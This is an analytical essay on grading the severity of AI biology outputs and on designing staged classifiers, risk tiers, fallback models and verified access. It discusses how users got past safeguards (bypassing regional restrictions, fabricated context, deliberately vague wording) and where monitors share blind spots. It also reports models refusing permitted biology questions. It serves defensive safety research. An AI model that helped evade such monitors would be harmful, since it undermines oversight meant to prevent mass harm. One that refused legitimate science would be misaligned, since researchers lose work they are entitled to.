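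Comparing a judge with experts also cannot show that the judge is better than they are. If the judge correctly flags a danger that every expert misses, the comparison counts this as the judge's mistake, as initially happened in Cecil and Freedman's medical study. A fair test of whether models are more accurate than their graders therefore needs some answers whose quality does not depend on anyone's opinion.

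Researchers could use harmless laboratory work to compare how well experts and models judge whether a protocol works. They could take a protocol known to work, make a second version with an error that causes it to fail, and check both in the laboratory. Then they could ask experts and models which version works. If the models did better, developers would have good reason to trust them over the experts on that question, at least for similar techniques.

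Developers could already publish more about the judges they use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, asks them to state whether they checked an automated grader against human graders or another automated grader, and how well the two agreed. If they used human experts, they should also report how many and with what qualifications. For a severity score, reporting agreement on the most dangerous answers separately would help.

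Laboratory checks can show whether instructions work, but not how many people a weapon would kill. Experts can only guess at the death toll, so a model that matched them perfectly would have learned to reproduce their guesses.

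## Why the same text can be harmless or dangerous

Even a judge that knew all the relevant science could give an answer the wrong severity score, because the harm an answer can do depends partly on the person who receives it. The argument has five steps:

1. How much harm an answer could help cause depends on who asks, what they already have and what else they have been told.
2. A classifier sees only a text or one conversation, which often leaves these things out.
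3. Two people can therefore send the same request and get the same answer, although it is harmless for one of them and dangerous for the other.
4. A classifier gives identical inputs identical scores, so its score is wrong for at least one of them.
5. More labelled data cannot remove this error, because the missing information is not in the text.

### One request from two senders

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs to know this, but so does someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system.

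Suppose 100 people ask this question. For 99 of them, the answer deserves a severity score of 0 out of 10. The last person has everything else needed for a weapon, so for that person it deserves a 10. With a squared-error penalty, the best single score is the average, 0.1, and the average squared error is

(99 × 0.1² + 1 × 9.9²) / 100 = 0.99

In general, no classifier that sees only the text can get its average squared error below

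average over texts of Var(S | T)

which is how much the right score S varies among people who send the same text T. All 100 labels in the example are correct. A million more correct labels would give a more precise estimate of the 0.1 and leave the error at 0.99.

A developer might never notice this error. If the labellers also see only the text, they will probably give all 100 copies the same label, and a classifier that reproduces that label will have no measured error.

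A company that has to treat all 100 people alike should still base its decision on the average harm, just as the earlier rule for flagging exchanges used the average harm from letting one through. Blocking the question could be the right policy for the group even though it is wrong for 99 of its members.

Defining severity as the worst harm a text could help anyone cause would give much of virology a high score, because almost any fact in the field could be the last one somebody needs to cause that harm. Intent would not affect the score, since it affects how likely the harm is and not how many people would die. A vaccine researcher and an attacker would therefore get the same score for the same text, which would not help a company decide whom to answer.

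The problem also arises outside biology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an early version of the argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil. They point out that a phishing email, which tricks people into clicking a harmful link, can be an ordinary email about a deadline. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model that wrote the email has no access to.

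### What happens when a judge sees the context

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much the safety score of the same text changes with the user. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions about health and personal finance. OpenAI's o3 then rated each answer from 1 to 7 for safety, once for a generic user and once for a user with a detailed profile. For the most vulnerable users, the average fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For the least vulnerable users, it stayed at 5 or rose to 6.

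Adding some of the missing details to the question did not close the gap, even when professionals had picked the details that mattered most for safety. This is good evidence that a judge's scores depend on context, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is, because nobody compared o3's ratings with human ones. The harm in this study also falls on the person asking, who needs safe advice and so has a reason to describe themselves honestly. An attacker has a reason to lie, and as Wybitul points out, users can easily fabricate the context that a system infers from a chat.

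Training causes some errors that look like they come from missing context. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested probes, which read a language model's internal activity, on five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The probes were trained on ordinary datasets of harmful and harmless requests, and they had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on similar data. Schwarz then tested them on 70 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair had the same topic and similar phrasing, but one asked for something harmful and the other for legitimate work.

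| | Lowest of the five models | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC on the 70 pairs | 0.701 | 0.860 |
| Harmful requests caught | 94.3% | 100% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 68.6% | 98.6% |

The probes usually scored the harmful request in a pair above the harmless one, but scores from different pairs overlapped so much that no single threshold worked well. Even with new thresholds chosen for this kind of data, the average of the two error rates was between 23% and 33%.

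When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs, the probes could distinguish harmless from dangerous requests for all three models tested. The wording already contained the information needed to tell the requests apart, and better training data made it usable. However, Schwarz labelled the requests as written and did not test what happens when a user leaves out the purpose or lies about it.

*OpenSafeIntent* (2026) similarly uses benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of each task. It keeps the subject and level of detail the same across versions, so a model cannot do well just by reacting to technical language. The ideal response to an ambiguous request is limited help. This is sensible, but everyone who sends the ambiguous version still gets the same limited answer.

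### Five cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for biological research that could have supported weapons development. The users had bypassed the company's regional restrictions, and Anthropic banned their accounts. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and wrote that "we do not assert that they intended harm".

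| Case | Research | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, with the work planned at a military research institute | Blocked |
| 2 | A study of how a highly dangerous bird flu adapts to mammals | Confined to Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3 | A grant application to study how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, disable immune defences | Passed |
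| 4 | An atlas of venom peptides (short proteins) and software to optimise them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers and antidepressants | Largely passed |
| 5 | The redesign of toxins on a computer for a national research programme | Largely passed |

The first two cases fell within the area Anthropic built its classifiers to restrict, which includes constructing more dangerous pathogens. In the second case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with the weaker models over several weeks. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help. The chikungunya research also continued after the block, and Claude later helped edit some of the resulting written work.

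The third application passed because it was dual-use research explicitly focused on weakening a virus. Claude Opus 5 drafted all of it in about an hour, including the main hypothesis and the experimental design. Anthropic notes that knowledge of the genes involved is just as useful for preserving or strengthening a virus. The first and third cases were both grant applications about how viruses evade immunity, but their stated aims and results were opposite.

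The classifiers let the last two cases through by design. They are meant to keep novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these projects concerned new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. In the fifth case, the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of a bacterial toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. A link to such an institution was therefore a poor guide to whether a particular project was dangerous.

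### How outside experts read the cases

Anthropic runs the classifiers and is the only source for these five cases. It chose which cases to publish, and it could not have included any that both its classifiers and its investigators missed. The first two cases show that the classifiers can restrict this kind of research, but not how often they do.

Outside experts disagreed about what the cases mean. The biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz argues in *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) that nobody can determine from this evidence whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. All the pathogens occur naturally in parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious by itself. Military involvement is not proof either, because the US military also funds research on infectious diseases to protect its troops. To reach a judgement, Koblentz would want to see the researchers' publications,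 institutions and funding, and other evidence that the country has an active programme.

Hidden identities are similarly ambiguous. According to Koblentz, they could indicate a secret programme or just scientists who want the best tools for their careers.

Two experts who reviewed the report before publication were more alarmed. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, who called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist and former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw real-world evidence that bad actors were using AI covertly. Both went further than Anthropic, which does not claim to know what the scientists intended. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that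 the company did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon.

Koblentz's caution fits the published evidence better. Weber may be right about some of the cases, but Anthropic has not published enough to show it. The disagreement also suggests that severity labels may be unreliable, because these experts knew far more than a classifier that sees one exchange and still drew different conclusions.

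*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review of related work by Anthropic, agreed with the company that this model probably could not replace the specialised expertise needed for a new chemical or biological weapon. It also noted that the finding depends heavily on a few human experts. The review covers what the model can do, not whether Anthropic judged these five users correctly.

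### Alarming language as a misleading cue

Anthropic argues that overt malicious intent often suggests a lack of sophistication, because a capable attacker would hide it. Some people may contribute to a weapon without knowing it. The Soviet Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. If they had used a chatbot, their messages would have shown no malicious intent.

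Whether a quiet expert is more dangerous than an openly malicious novice depends on two probabilities. The numbers below are invented.

| User | Chance of intending mass harm | Chance of success with the model's help, if they try | Combined chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice who asks openly for a weapon | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Expert with a plausible project | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |

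Here the expert is ten times as dangerous as the novice, although the novice is a thousand times as likely to intend harm. A classifier that ranked the two by alarming language would get the order wrong. But if only one expert in a million intended harm, the expert's combined chance would fall to 1 in 100 million, and the novice would be more dangerous.

Nobody knows how often open threats come from capable people. Anthropic did not publish a figure, and its five cases cannot provide one because the company selected them for being notable. Its claim is plausible as a general tendency, but the cases only illustrate it.

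Open malice is also a more useful warning sign if novices are the main worry. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who saw AI's chief threat as lowering the barrier for less skilled actors and states. Those are the people most likely to reveal their intentions. Open threats are therefore still worth investigating, as long as companies do not treat calm, technical language as evidence that a request is safe.

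### Whether a classifier can allow benefit and prevent harm

Anthropic argues from the toxin cases that a classifier "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", because nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use areas.

When a harmless user and a dangerous one send exactly the same text, a classifier must allow both or block both. But the toxin cases are weak evidence for any broader claim, because the classifier was not designed to block that kind of research. They do not show whether a classifier built for that purpose could have told the worrying projects from the others.

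*SRD-GUARD* (2026) describes a defence that tries to expose hidden intent by rewriting a prompt and having four language models score the original and rewritten versions. Its developers concede that it cannot achieve perfect protection without refusing some harmless requests.

That result still concerns only one system. Schwarz's matched-pair experiment shows that better training can reduce both kinds of error when the wording contains a clue. The defensible version of Anthropic's claim is that no classifier can avoid both errors completely. The lowest achievable error depends on how often harmful and harmless users write the same thing, which nobody seems to have measured.

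Blocking by content can turn away legitimate users. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked six models, some at more than one setting, about a way to remove human cells from patient samples so that sequencing can identify the microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. All the others answered, and the molecular biologist who wrote the prompt scored two freely downloadable models' answers at 85%. The refusal inconvenienced a legitimate user and would hardly have slowed an attacker, who could have asked another model. But this was only one prompt, and the same company's Opus 5 answered it.

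### Content that is dangerous in almost anyone's hands

The argument from missing context is weaker for the most extreme content. Releasing a complete, working protocol for a pandemic weapon would be dangerous even if nearly everyone who asked for it had good intentions. Few people need the whole protocol for legitimate work, so blocking it does little harm.

*Blind Refusal* (2026) counts knowledge as "independently dangerous" if someone could take it from an answer and use it to cause harm in a completely different context. This test is too broad to define catastrophic content, because it also covers lockpicking and forged documents. But it is useful for such cases, because applying it means judging the answer itself by what else people could do with it.

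Narayanan and Kapoor also make exceptions for content they describe as wrong regardless of what anyone does with it, such as AI-generated sexual images of children, and they support training models to refuse it. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that safeguards in the model itself sometimes make sense, while others belong in the wider system.

A text can also reveal how much harm is possible without revealing who the user is or what they intend. Of Anthropic's five cases, the bird flu research could probably have done the most harm, because a strain that spread easily between people could cause a pandemic. The venoms and toxins could be deadly, but they cannot spread from person to person.

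A classifier could therefore learn to rate a full protocol for a pandemic weapon as more severe than a recipe for a poison. The missing context matters most for partial help, such as answering one technical question or correcting one failed step. This limitation is serious because people building a weapon would probably ask for partial help far more often than for a full protocol.

### What account history adds

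A company can recover some of the missing context by looking at more than one exchange. *GLiGuard* reports that its classifier, which reads each prompt separately, missed some prompts that were harmful only in the context of the wider conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that judging an account is much easier than judging a query, because an account may have made hundreds of queries and analysts can take their time studying them.

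Even weak clues can add up. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and each message an attacker sends is 1.1 times as likely to come from an attacker as from a legitimate researcher. If the messages are independent clues, 50 of them multiply the odds by

1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117

and raise them from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 85. Real messages are not independent, so the true gain would be smaller. If an attacker has a perfect cover story, each message multiplies the odds by 1, and so do 50 of them.

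Anthropic's cases show that users sometimes reveal context themselves. The chikungunya application showed where the work would take place, and the fourth researcher's conversations with Claude showed that the project had state support. A classifier with access to a user's whole account could in principle use such facts. But much of what Koblentz would want to know, including whether the country has a weapons programme, would not be in any chat.

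Anthropic concludes that safe access to advanced help with biology will require information about accounts and institutions, along with programmes that admit only trusted users. Verified credentials would distinguish a professional virologist from someone pretending to be one, but they would not reveal what the virologist intends.

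## Rules, risk tiers and staged escalation as alternatives

A company does not need a severity score for every output if experts decide in advance which kinds of output it should block. The classifier then only has to check whether an answer meets a written condition, such as "corrects a failed step in work on a pathogen from this list", which is a narrower task than estimating how many people the answer could help kill.

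Risk tiers still require judgements of severity, but experts make them once for each category, with time to debate and look things up. A classifier that scores severity has to judge every output separately, in a fraction of a second and from the text alone.

Most annotators would not realise how dangerous the dry laboratory correction from the earlier examples is. But many could recognise that it concerns a listed pathogen and offers a fix for a failed step, which is all they need to apply the rule. The drawback is that the same rule would also block a correction that doesn't work, and one that a vaccine researcher needs.

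### Three tiers of biology questions

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 542 test questions that sorts biology into three tiers, each with its own access policy. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the questions by hand. Every question went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval.

| Set | Questions | What it covers | Who should get an answer |
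| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow range of the most dangerous topics, such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens | Nobody, apart from specially vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) | 149 | Research with legitimate uses and notable potential for misuse, such as general methods of virus engineering | Verified researchers with institutional oversight |
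| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions about risky subjects, such as the history of bioweapons treaties | Everyone |

The tiers are a coarse severity scale for topics. Each tier leads directly to an action, so nobody has to choose a threshold. The scale does not rank anything within a tier, even though the top tier includes both crop diseases and pandemic viruses.

Marshall and colleagues asked 52 models each question ten times between April and July 2026. Three small language models then judged whether each answer contained the specific substance the question had asked for. They ignored warnings and disclaimers and did not judge whether the information was correct. This test is a rule used in place of a severity score. The three judges reached consensus on about 96% of the answers they graded.

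Models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the questions in the two restricted sets combined. Most models answered more than 98% of the permitted questions, but the strictest models answered fewer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the largest share of restricted questions and answered only 76.3% of the permitted ones.

Stricter safeguards don't always worsen results on permitted questions this much. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of restricted questions in May and 73.5% in July, while its results on permitted questions barely changed. All the refusals in May came from the model itself, but almost all of those in July came from the service around it.

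The published list of mistakes by the four strictest models can also be used to compare the two restricted tiers. A restricted question counts as a mistake if the model refused it in six or fewer of ten attempts.

| Model | Mistakes in the top tier | Mistakes in the second tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 of 249 (4.4%) | 3 of 149 (2.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 of 249 (6.8%) | 3 of 149 (2.0%) |
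| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 of 249 (7.2%) | 4 of 149 (2.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19 of 249 (7.6%) | 5 of 149 (3.4%) |

All four models have higher error rates on the top tier than on the second, the opposite of what we would expect if refusals followed severity. One topic, which the paper does not name, accounts for most of the difference. Without it, the top-tier rates fall to between 2.1% and 3.8%, still slightly above those of the second tier. The numbers are small, and the top-tier questions may be harder to recognise. Even so, the results suggest that a model can refuse nearly everything it should without distinguishing the worst requests from the merely risky ones.

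### Yes-or-no questions written by experts

A tier applies to a whole topic, but experts can also write conditions for a single request. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) provides such conditions for 500 requests that red-teamers designed to get past models' safeguards. The requests cover weapons, political violence and crime, and 180 concern chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

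For each request, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about the answer. The questions for a chemical weapon request include whether the answer gives instructions, specifies quantities and names the necessary equipment. Several language models answer each question, and the majority answer is used. Every request also has a harmless counterpart to test whether a model refuses too often. The counterpart of one chemical weapon request asks how to make aspirin.

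The results are on two scales from 0 to 100, and lower is better on both.

| Model (2025 or earlier) | Average risk | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8 |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | 0.06 |

This format suits language-model judges, which agree most closely with people when a rubric has checkable criteria. The expert has already decided which details matter for this request, so the judge only has to find them.

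The total is still a poor measure of severity. If each "yes" is worth one point, an answer about fraud that meets all five of its conditions would score 100%, the same as an answer about a nerve agent that meets all of its own. A list of quantities also gets a point even when the quantities are wrong, unless an expert wrote a question about their accuracy. And a simple count gives a list of common equipment the same weight as the one detail an attacker could not find elsewhere.

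Instead of adding up points, a company could block any answer that meets one decisive condition or a particular combination of conditions. The main obstacle is that experts can prepare questions for 500 test requests but not for every request real users send, so for live traffic they have to write general rules. Even general rules are hard to write for some subjects. Knight and colleagues left out offensive hacking, partly because objective thresholds of risk were hard to set.

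### Lists of dangerous organisms and DNA

The simplest rule is to block every question about a pathogen or toxin on a list of dangerous agents, which governments already keep. Marshall and colleagues marked the restricted questions that concern a listed agent and found 82 of the 249 in the top tier (33%) and 92 of the 149 in the second tier (62%). The rule would therefore miss two thirds of the most dangerous questions and restrict the second tier more heavily than the first. The team deliberately left the names of organisms out of some questions, so a list might do better on real traffic. But it cannot cover the many dangerous methods that work for more than one organism.

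Lists are more effective for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Many companies that make DNA compare each order with a database of sequences from controlled pathogens and toxins. If part of an order closely matches an entry, staff check who the customer is and why they want the DNA. Experts have already decided what belongs in the database, so the software only has to measure how similar the order is to each entry.

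A customer cannot make a listed sequence look harmless by describing it politely. The database is also easy to update. Once experts add a sequence, the software will recognise an exact copy in the next order, whereas retraining a text classifier on a new example does not guarantee that it will recognise that example later. False alarms still happen because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives, so staff review the matches.

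The weakness of a list is that it contains only what experts already know about. Proteins with quite different sequences can work in similar ways, and design software can propose sequences that do not exist in nature. In an invented example, screening catches 99% of orders that copy a listed sequence and 20% of orders for new designs with the same function. If 5% of dangerous orders are new designs, it catches

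0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.20 ≈ 95%

of them. If new designs rise to half of all dangerous orders, the figure falls to about 60%, although the software and the list are exactly as good as before.

Other software can predict what an unfamiliar sequence would do. This covers new designs, but a prediction is less certain than a comparison against a list. Such predictions are also hard to check, and no laboratory test has confirmed Quan and colleagues' toxin filters, for example.

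### From a topic filter to a human expert

Companies combine broad and narrow rules by checking text in stages. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent*, a 2025 safety report on a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks, describes a system with two automated stages. A fast classifier first checks whether a text is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model compares the text with a written policy to determine whether the user may see it. The system checks users' messages, the model's use of outside tools and its final answers.

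The first stage checks whether a text is biological and doesn't measure harm. OpenAI tested it on texts labelled only as biological or not, and chose a threshold that catches at least 95% of the biological ones. People with no knowledge of weapons could supply such labels, and examples are plentiful.

The written policy for the second stage has three main categories:

- **Biological weaponization** is help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use.
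- **High-risk dual use** is help that gives meaningful uplift in designing, modifying, growing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, even for a vaccine.
- **Low-risk dual use** is general scientific explanation that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar system with an additional check for the two more capable models in the family. Classifiers monitor the model's internal activity while it generates an answer. If they detect signs of harmful content, the system pauses the output, and a separate check determines whether to block the rest or let it continue.

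Human experts get involved later, because nobody can read an answer before a user sees it. When an account reaches a set level of risk, OpenAI may pass it to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. The company can then monitor the account more closely, restrict it, invite the user to apply for verified access, or ban them. In 2025, its reviewers included experts on biological threats, and the company said it might notify the police in extreme cases.

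### What a second check does to the numbers

The earlier base-rate example ended with 9.5 true alarms and about 100,000 false ones. Suppose a slower check examines all of these and keeps 90% of the true alarms but only 0.5% of the false ones. Experts then read the alarms it keeps, and retain 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones (all these rates are invented).

| Stage | Catastrophic exchanges left | Harmless exchanges left | Precision |
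| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All traffic | 10 | 99,999,990 | 0.00001% |
| After the first classifier | 9.5 | about 100,000 | 0.01% |
| After the second check | 8.6 | about 500 | 1.7% |
| After expert review | 7.7 | about 25 | 24% |

The second check multiplies the odds that an alarm is true by 0.90 / 0.005 = 180. Precision is still only 1.7%, but at five minutes per alarm, the experts' workload falls from more than 8,000 hours to about 42.

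Staging also saves computing power. If the slow check costs 100 times as much as the fast one, running it on every exchange would cost 100 units each. Running it only on the 0.1% of exchanges that the fast classifier flags costs

1 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.1 units

per exchange on average. A company can therefore afford a much more careful second check than it could run on all its traffic.

Each stage also loses some catastrophic exchanges. The first classifier catches 95% of them, but only 77% remain after all three stages. No later stage can recover an exchange that the first one missed, so the first filter should be broad. For example, a topic filter might catch 99% of catastrophic exchanges and flag 1% of harmless ones. The second check would then receive a million false alarms instead of 100,000, and would have to be ten times as selective to leave the same 500.

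### When checks share blind spots

The calculation assumes that the second check can clear harmless texts that the first wrongly flagged, but these are difficult cases, such as a virologist's ordinary questions. If both checks react to the same alarming words, the second might keep 20% of the false alarms instead of 0.5%, which would leave 20,000 of them and reduce precision to only 0.04%. A company should therefore measure the second check on texts that the first has flagged rather than on ordinary traffic.

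Shared mistakes cause a different problem when any one safeguard can stop an answer. The model may refuse a request, and if it doesn't, a classifier may block its answer. If each misses 10% of dangerous requests and their misses are independent, 1% of those requests get past both. But if they miss the same requests, 10% get past both, as many as with one safeguard.

OpenAI trains its models' refusals separately from its classifiers to make their mistakes less alike. Its published figures suggest that some overlap remains between two other checks. On a deliberately difficult set of biology tests, its monitoring system caught 87.7% of high-risk cases from the prompt and 89.7% from the answer. If both figures describe the same cases and the misses were independent, the two checks together would miss

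0.123 × 0.103 ≈ 1.3%

The overall miss rate was 5.2%, about four times as high. This is unsurprising, since a case that looks harmless in the prompt often looks harmless in the answer too.

Different companies' models can also have the same blind spot. On the topic that Marshall and colleagues keep anonymous, 36 of the 52 models answered all 12 questions, and every model answered at least six. Those models came from ten developers, so separate training isn't enough to make safeguards independent. If everyone who writes the policies and labels overlooks the same danger, every stage will miss it. Policies written by different groups of experts would probably help more than another classifier that enforces the same policy.

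### A weaker model instead of a refusal

A company can pass a flagged request to a weaker model instead of allowing or blocking it, as Anthropic does with flagged biology requests to Claude Fable 5. The weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8 at the launch in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5 by August. Users see a message that the weaker model is responding, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*.

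Anthropic deliberately let the classifier flag a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless. Rerouting flagged requests was unpopular at first, and pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a swift backlash from AI researchers.

Falling back to a weaker model makes sense when a request is too risky for the strong model but too likely to be harmless to refuse. Let p be the probability that a request is catastrophic, L the expected loss if the strong model answers a catastrophic request, and W the smaller loss if the weak model does. Letting the strong model answer costs pL on average. If a fallback costs the user $1 in lost quality and a refusal costs $10, the average cost is $1 + pW for the fallback and $10 for the refusal. The table uses invented losses of $100,000 for L and $20,000 for W.

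| Response | After one flag (p about 1 in 10,500) | After two flags (p about 1.7%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Let the strong model answer | $9.50 | $1,680 |
| Pass to the weak model | $2.90 | $340 |
| Block | $10 | $10 |

The fallback has the lowest expected loss after one flag, but blocking does after two. A company could therefore use the fallback while the evidence is weak and block once a slower check agrees with the first. If both losses were ten times as large, blocking would be the better choice after the first flag too, so the choice still depends on a rough estimate of how bad the worst case is.

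The fallback works only if the weaker model is much less helpful to an attacker. In Anthropic's bird flu case, the weaker models gave mainly clerical help, which is some evidence that a fallback can meet this condition. But weaker models improve too, so a company has to retest the fallback whenever it changes the model behind it.

### Verified access

Verified access lets a company give different people different answers to the same question. Through its Trusted Access for Biology Research programme, OpenAI vets organisations by their institution, intended use and accountability arrangements, and allows those it approves some dual-use help that it blocks for other users. It still monitors their use and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

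Since November 2025, Anthropic has given exemptions at large organisations only to individual employees who can show that they need them, rather than to the whole organisation. It also considers whether the organisation's work could increase the risk of serious harm. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model available only to vetted organisations, and a Life Sciences Verification Program through which researchers can apply to use advanced capabilities.

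The arithmetic supports giving verified users more access, but not access to everything. Suppose verification makes attackers 100 times rarer. A request with one flag would have about a 1 in 1 million chance of being catastrophic. If L is $100,000, the expected loss is about 10 cents, so the company should let the strong model answer. If the request is for a complete pandemic weapon and L is $1 billion, the expected loss is about $950, so the company should block it even for verified users.

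BioTIER's access policy admits verified researchers to the second tier but not the first. Marshall and colleagues point out that nobody has yet deployed such verification systematically for AI and biology. Institutions also differ in how well they can supervise their staff.

### Where rules go wrong

Replacing a score with a rule still requires classification, because a person or system has to decide whether each text meets the rule's condition. OpenAI's policy restricts "meaningfully uplifting assistance", and deciding whether assistance is "meaningfully" uplifting requires much the same judgement as scoring severity. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that sorting questions into tiers involves subjective judgement about risk thresholds, even though every question had consensus approval.

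Written rules still have the practical advantage that people can find and correct a particular mistake. Nobody can say which part of a classifier's 0.83 score for a vaccine question is wrong, but if a written rule covers such questions by accident, experts can add an exception and generate new training examples for it. Anthropic did much the same when it rewrote Fable 5's biology rules to describe harmless uses in detail.

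New dangers are a more serious problem, because experts cannot write a rule for something they have not thought of. But a policy that describes a kind of help can cover more new cases than a list of names or sequences. OpenAI worked with outside experts to develop four scenarios for new biological threats, then used them to create six harmless stand-in tasks. Its safeguards caught 93.5% of the key prompts that red-teamers wrote while attempting these tasks. This is encouraging, but the test covered only scenarios that experts had thought of in advance, and the most worrying threat may be one they did not anticipate.

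Broad rules also block legitimate science. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating parts of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse, and a strict rule against help with toxins could have blocked that work.

BioTIER shows where models wrongly refuse permitted questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually refused 33 of the 144 permitted questions, including 23 of the 60 harmless questions about risky subjects. Marshall and colleagues conclude that the safeguards are too strict near the boundary rather than for biology in general. That is mostly right, but the model also usually refused ten of the 84 questions on ordinary subjects such as protein engineering and structural biology, a rate of 12% that would annoy many biologists.

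A rule also restricts only the systems that enforce it. The most permissive model in the BioTIER study answered 379 of the 398 restricted questions. Nobody scored the quality of its answers, so they may have been wrong or of little use. But if they were good, another company's strict policy would do little to stop someone who could switch models.

Finally, reviewers get tired. At a precision of 1.7%, they would read about 58 harmless cases for every dangerous one. Axelsson thought most people would lose faith in a system if even half its alarms were false. If fatigue lowered the share of dangerous cases they recognise from 90% to 60%, reviewers would find 5.1 of the 8.6 instead of 7.7. A company can limit this by keeping the workload small and mixing in known dangerous examples, which show whether reviewers are still paying attention. About 500 cases is manageable at ten a week over a year,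 but not in one afternoon.

### Where a score still helps

A rule is better than a severity score when a company has to make a final decision and the worst case is catastrophic. If experts have decided that nobody should get help with building a pandemic weapon, it makes no difference whether an answer would score 91 or 97. Using a score can also do harm, because a well-disguised answer might fall just below the threshold while clearly meeting the rule's written condition. Rules are also easier to explain to users who want to appeal, and easier for outsiders to check.

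A score is more useful for deciding what to read first. Suppose the experts have time for only 100 of the roughly 500 alarms left after the second check. If they pick at random, they can expect to see 1.7 of the 8.6 dangerous cases. If a rough severity score puts 60% of the dangerous cases in the top 100, they will see 5.1. The score doesn't need to be calibrated, because only the order matters. If the experts eventually read everything, a dangerous case ranked too low is found late but isn't missed.

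A company could also combine the two methods by sorting the queue by tier and using the score only to order cases within each tier. Every possible top-tier case would then come before the rest, so a possible weapon protocol would always rank above an insult, however high the insult's score.

A score based on alarming language would still put dry technical answers at the bottom of their tier. Reviewers could choose some of the 100 cases, perhaps 20, at random from the rest of the queue. If the score is good, they would find fewer dangerous cases that week, but without a random sample they couldn't learn what the score had been putting last.
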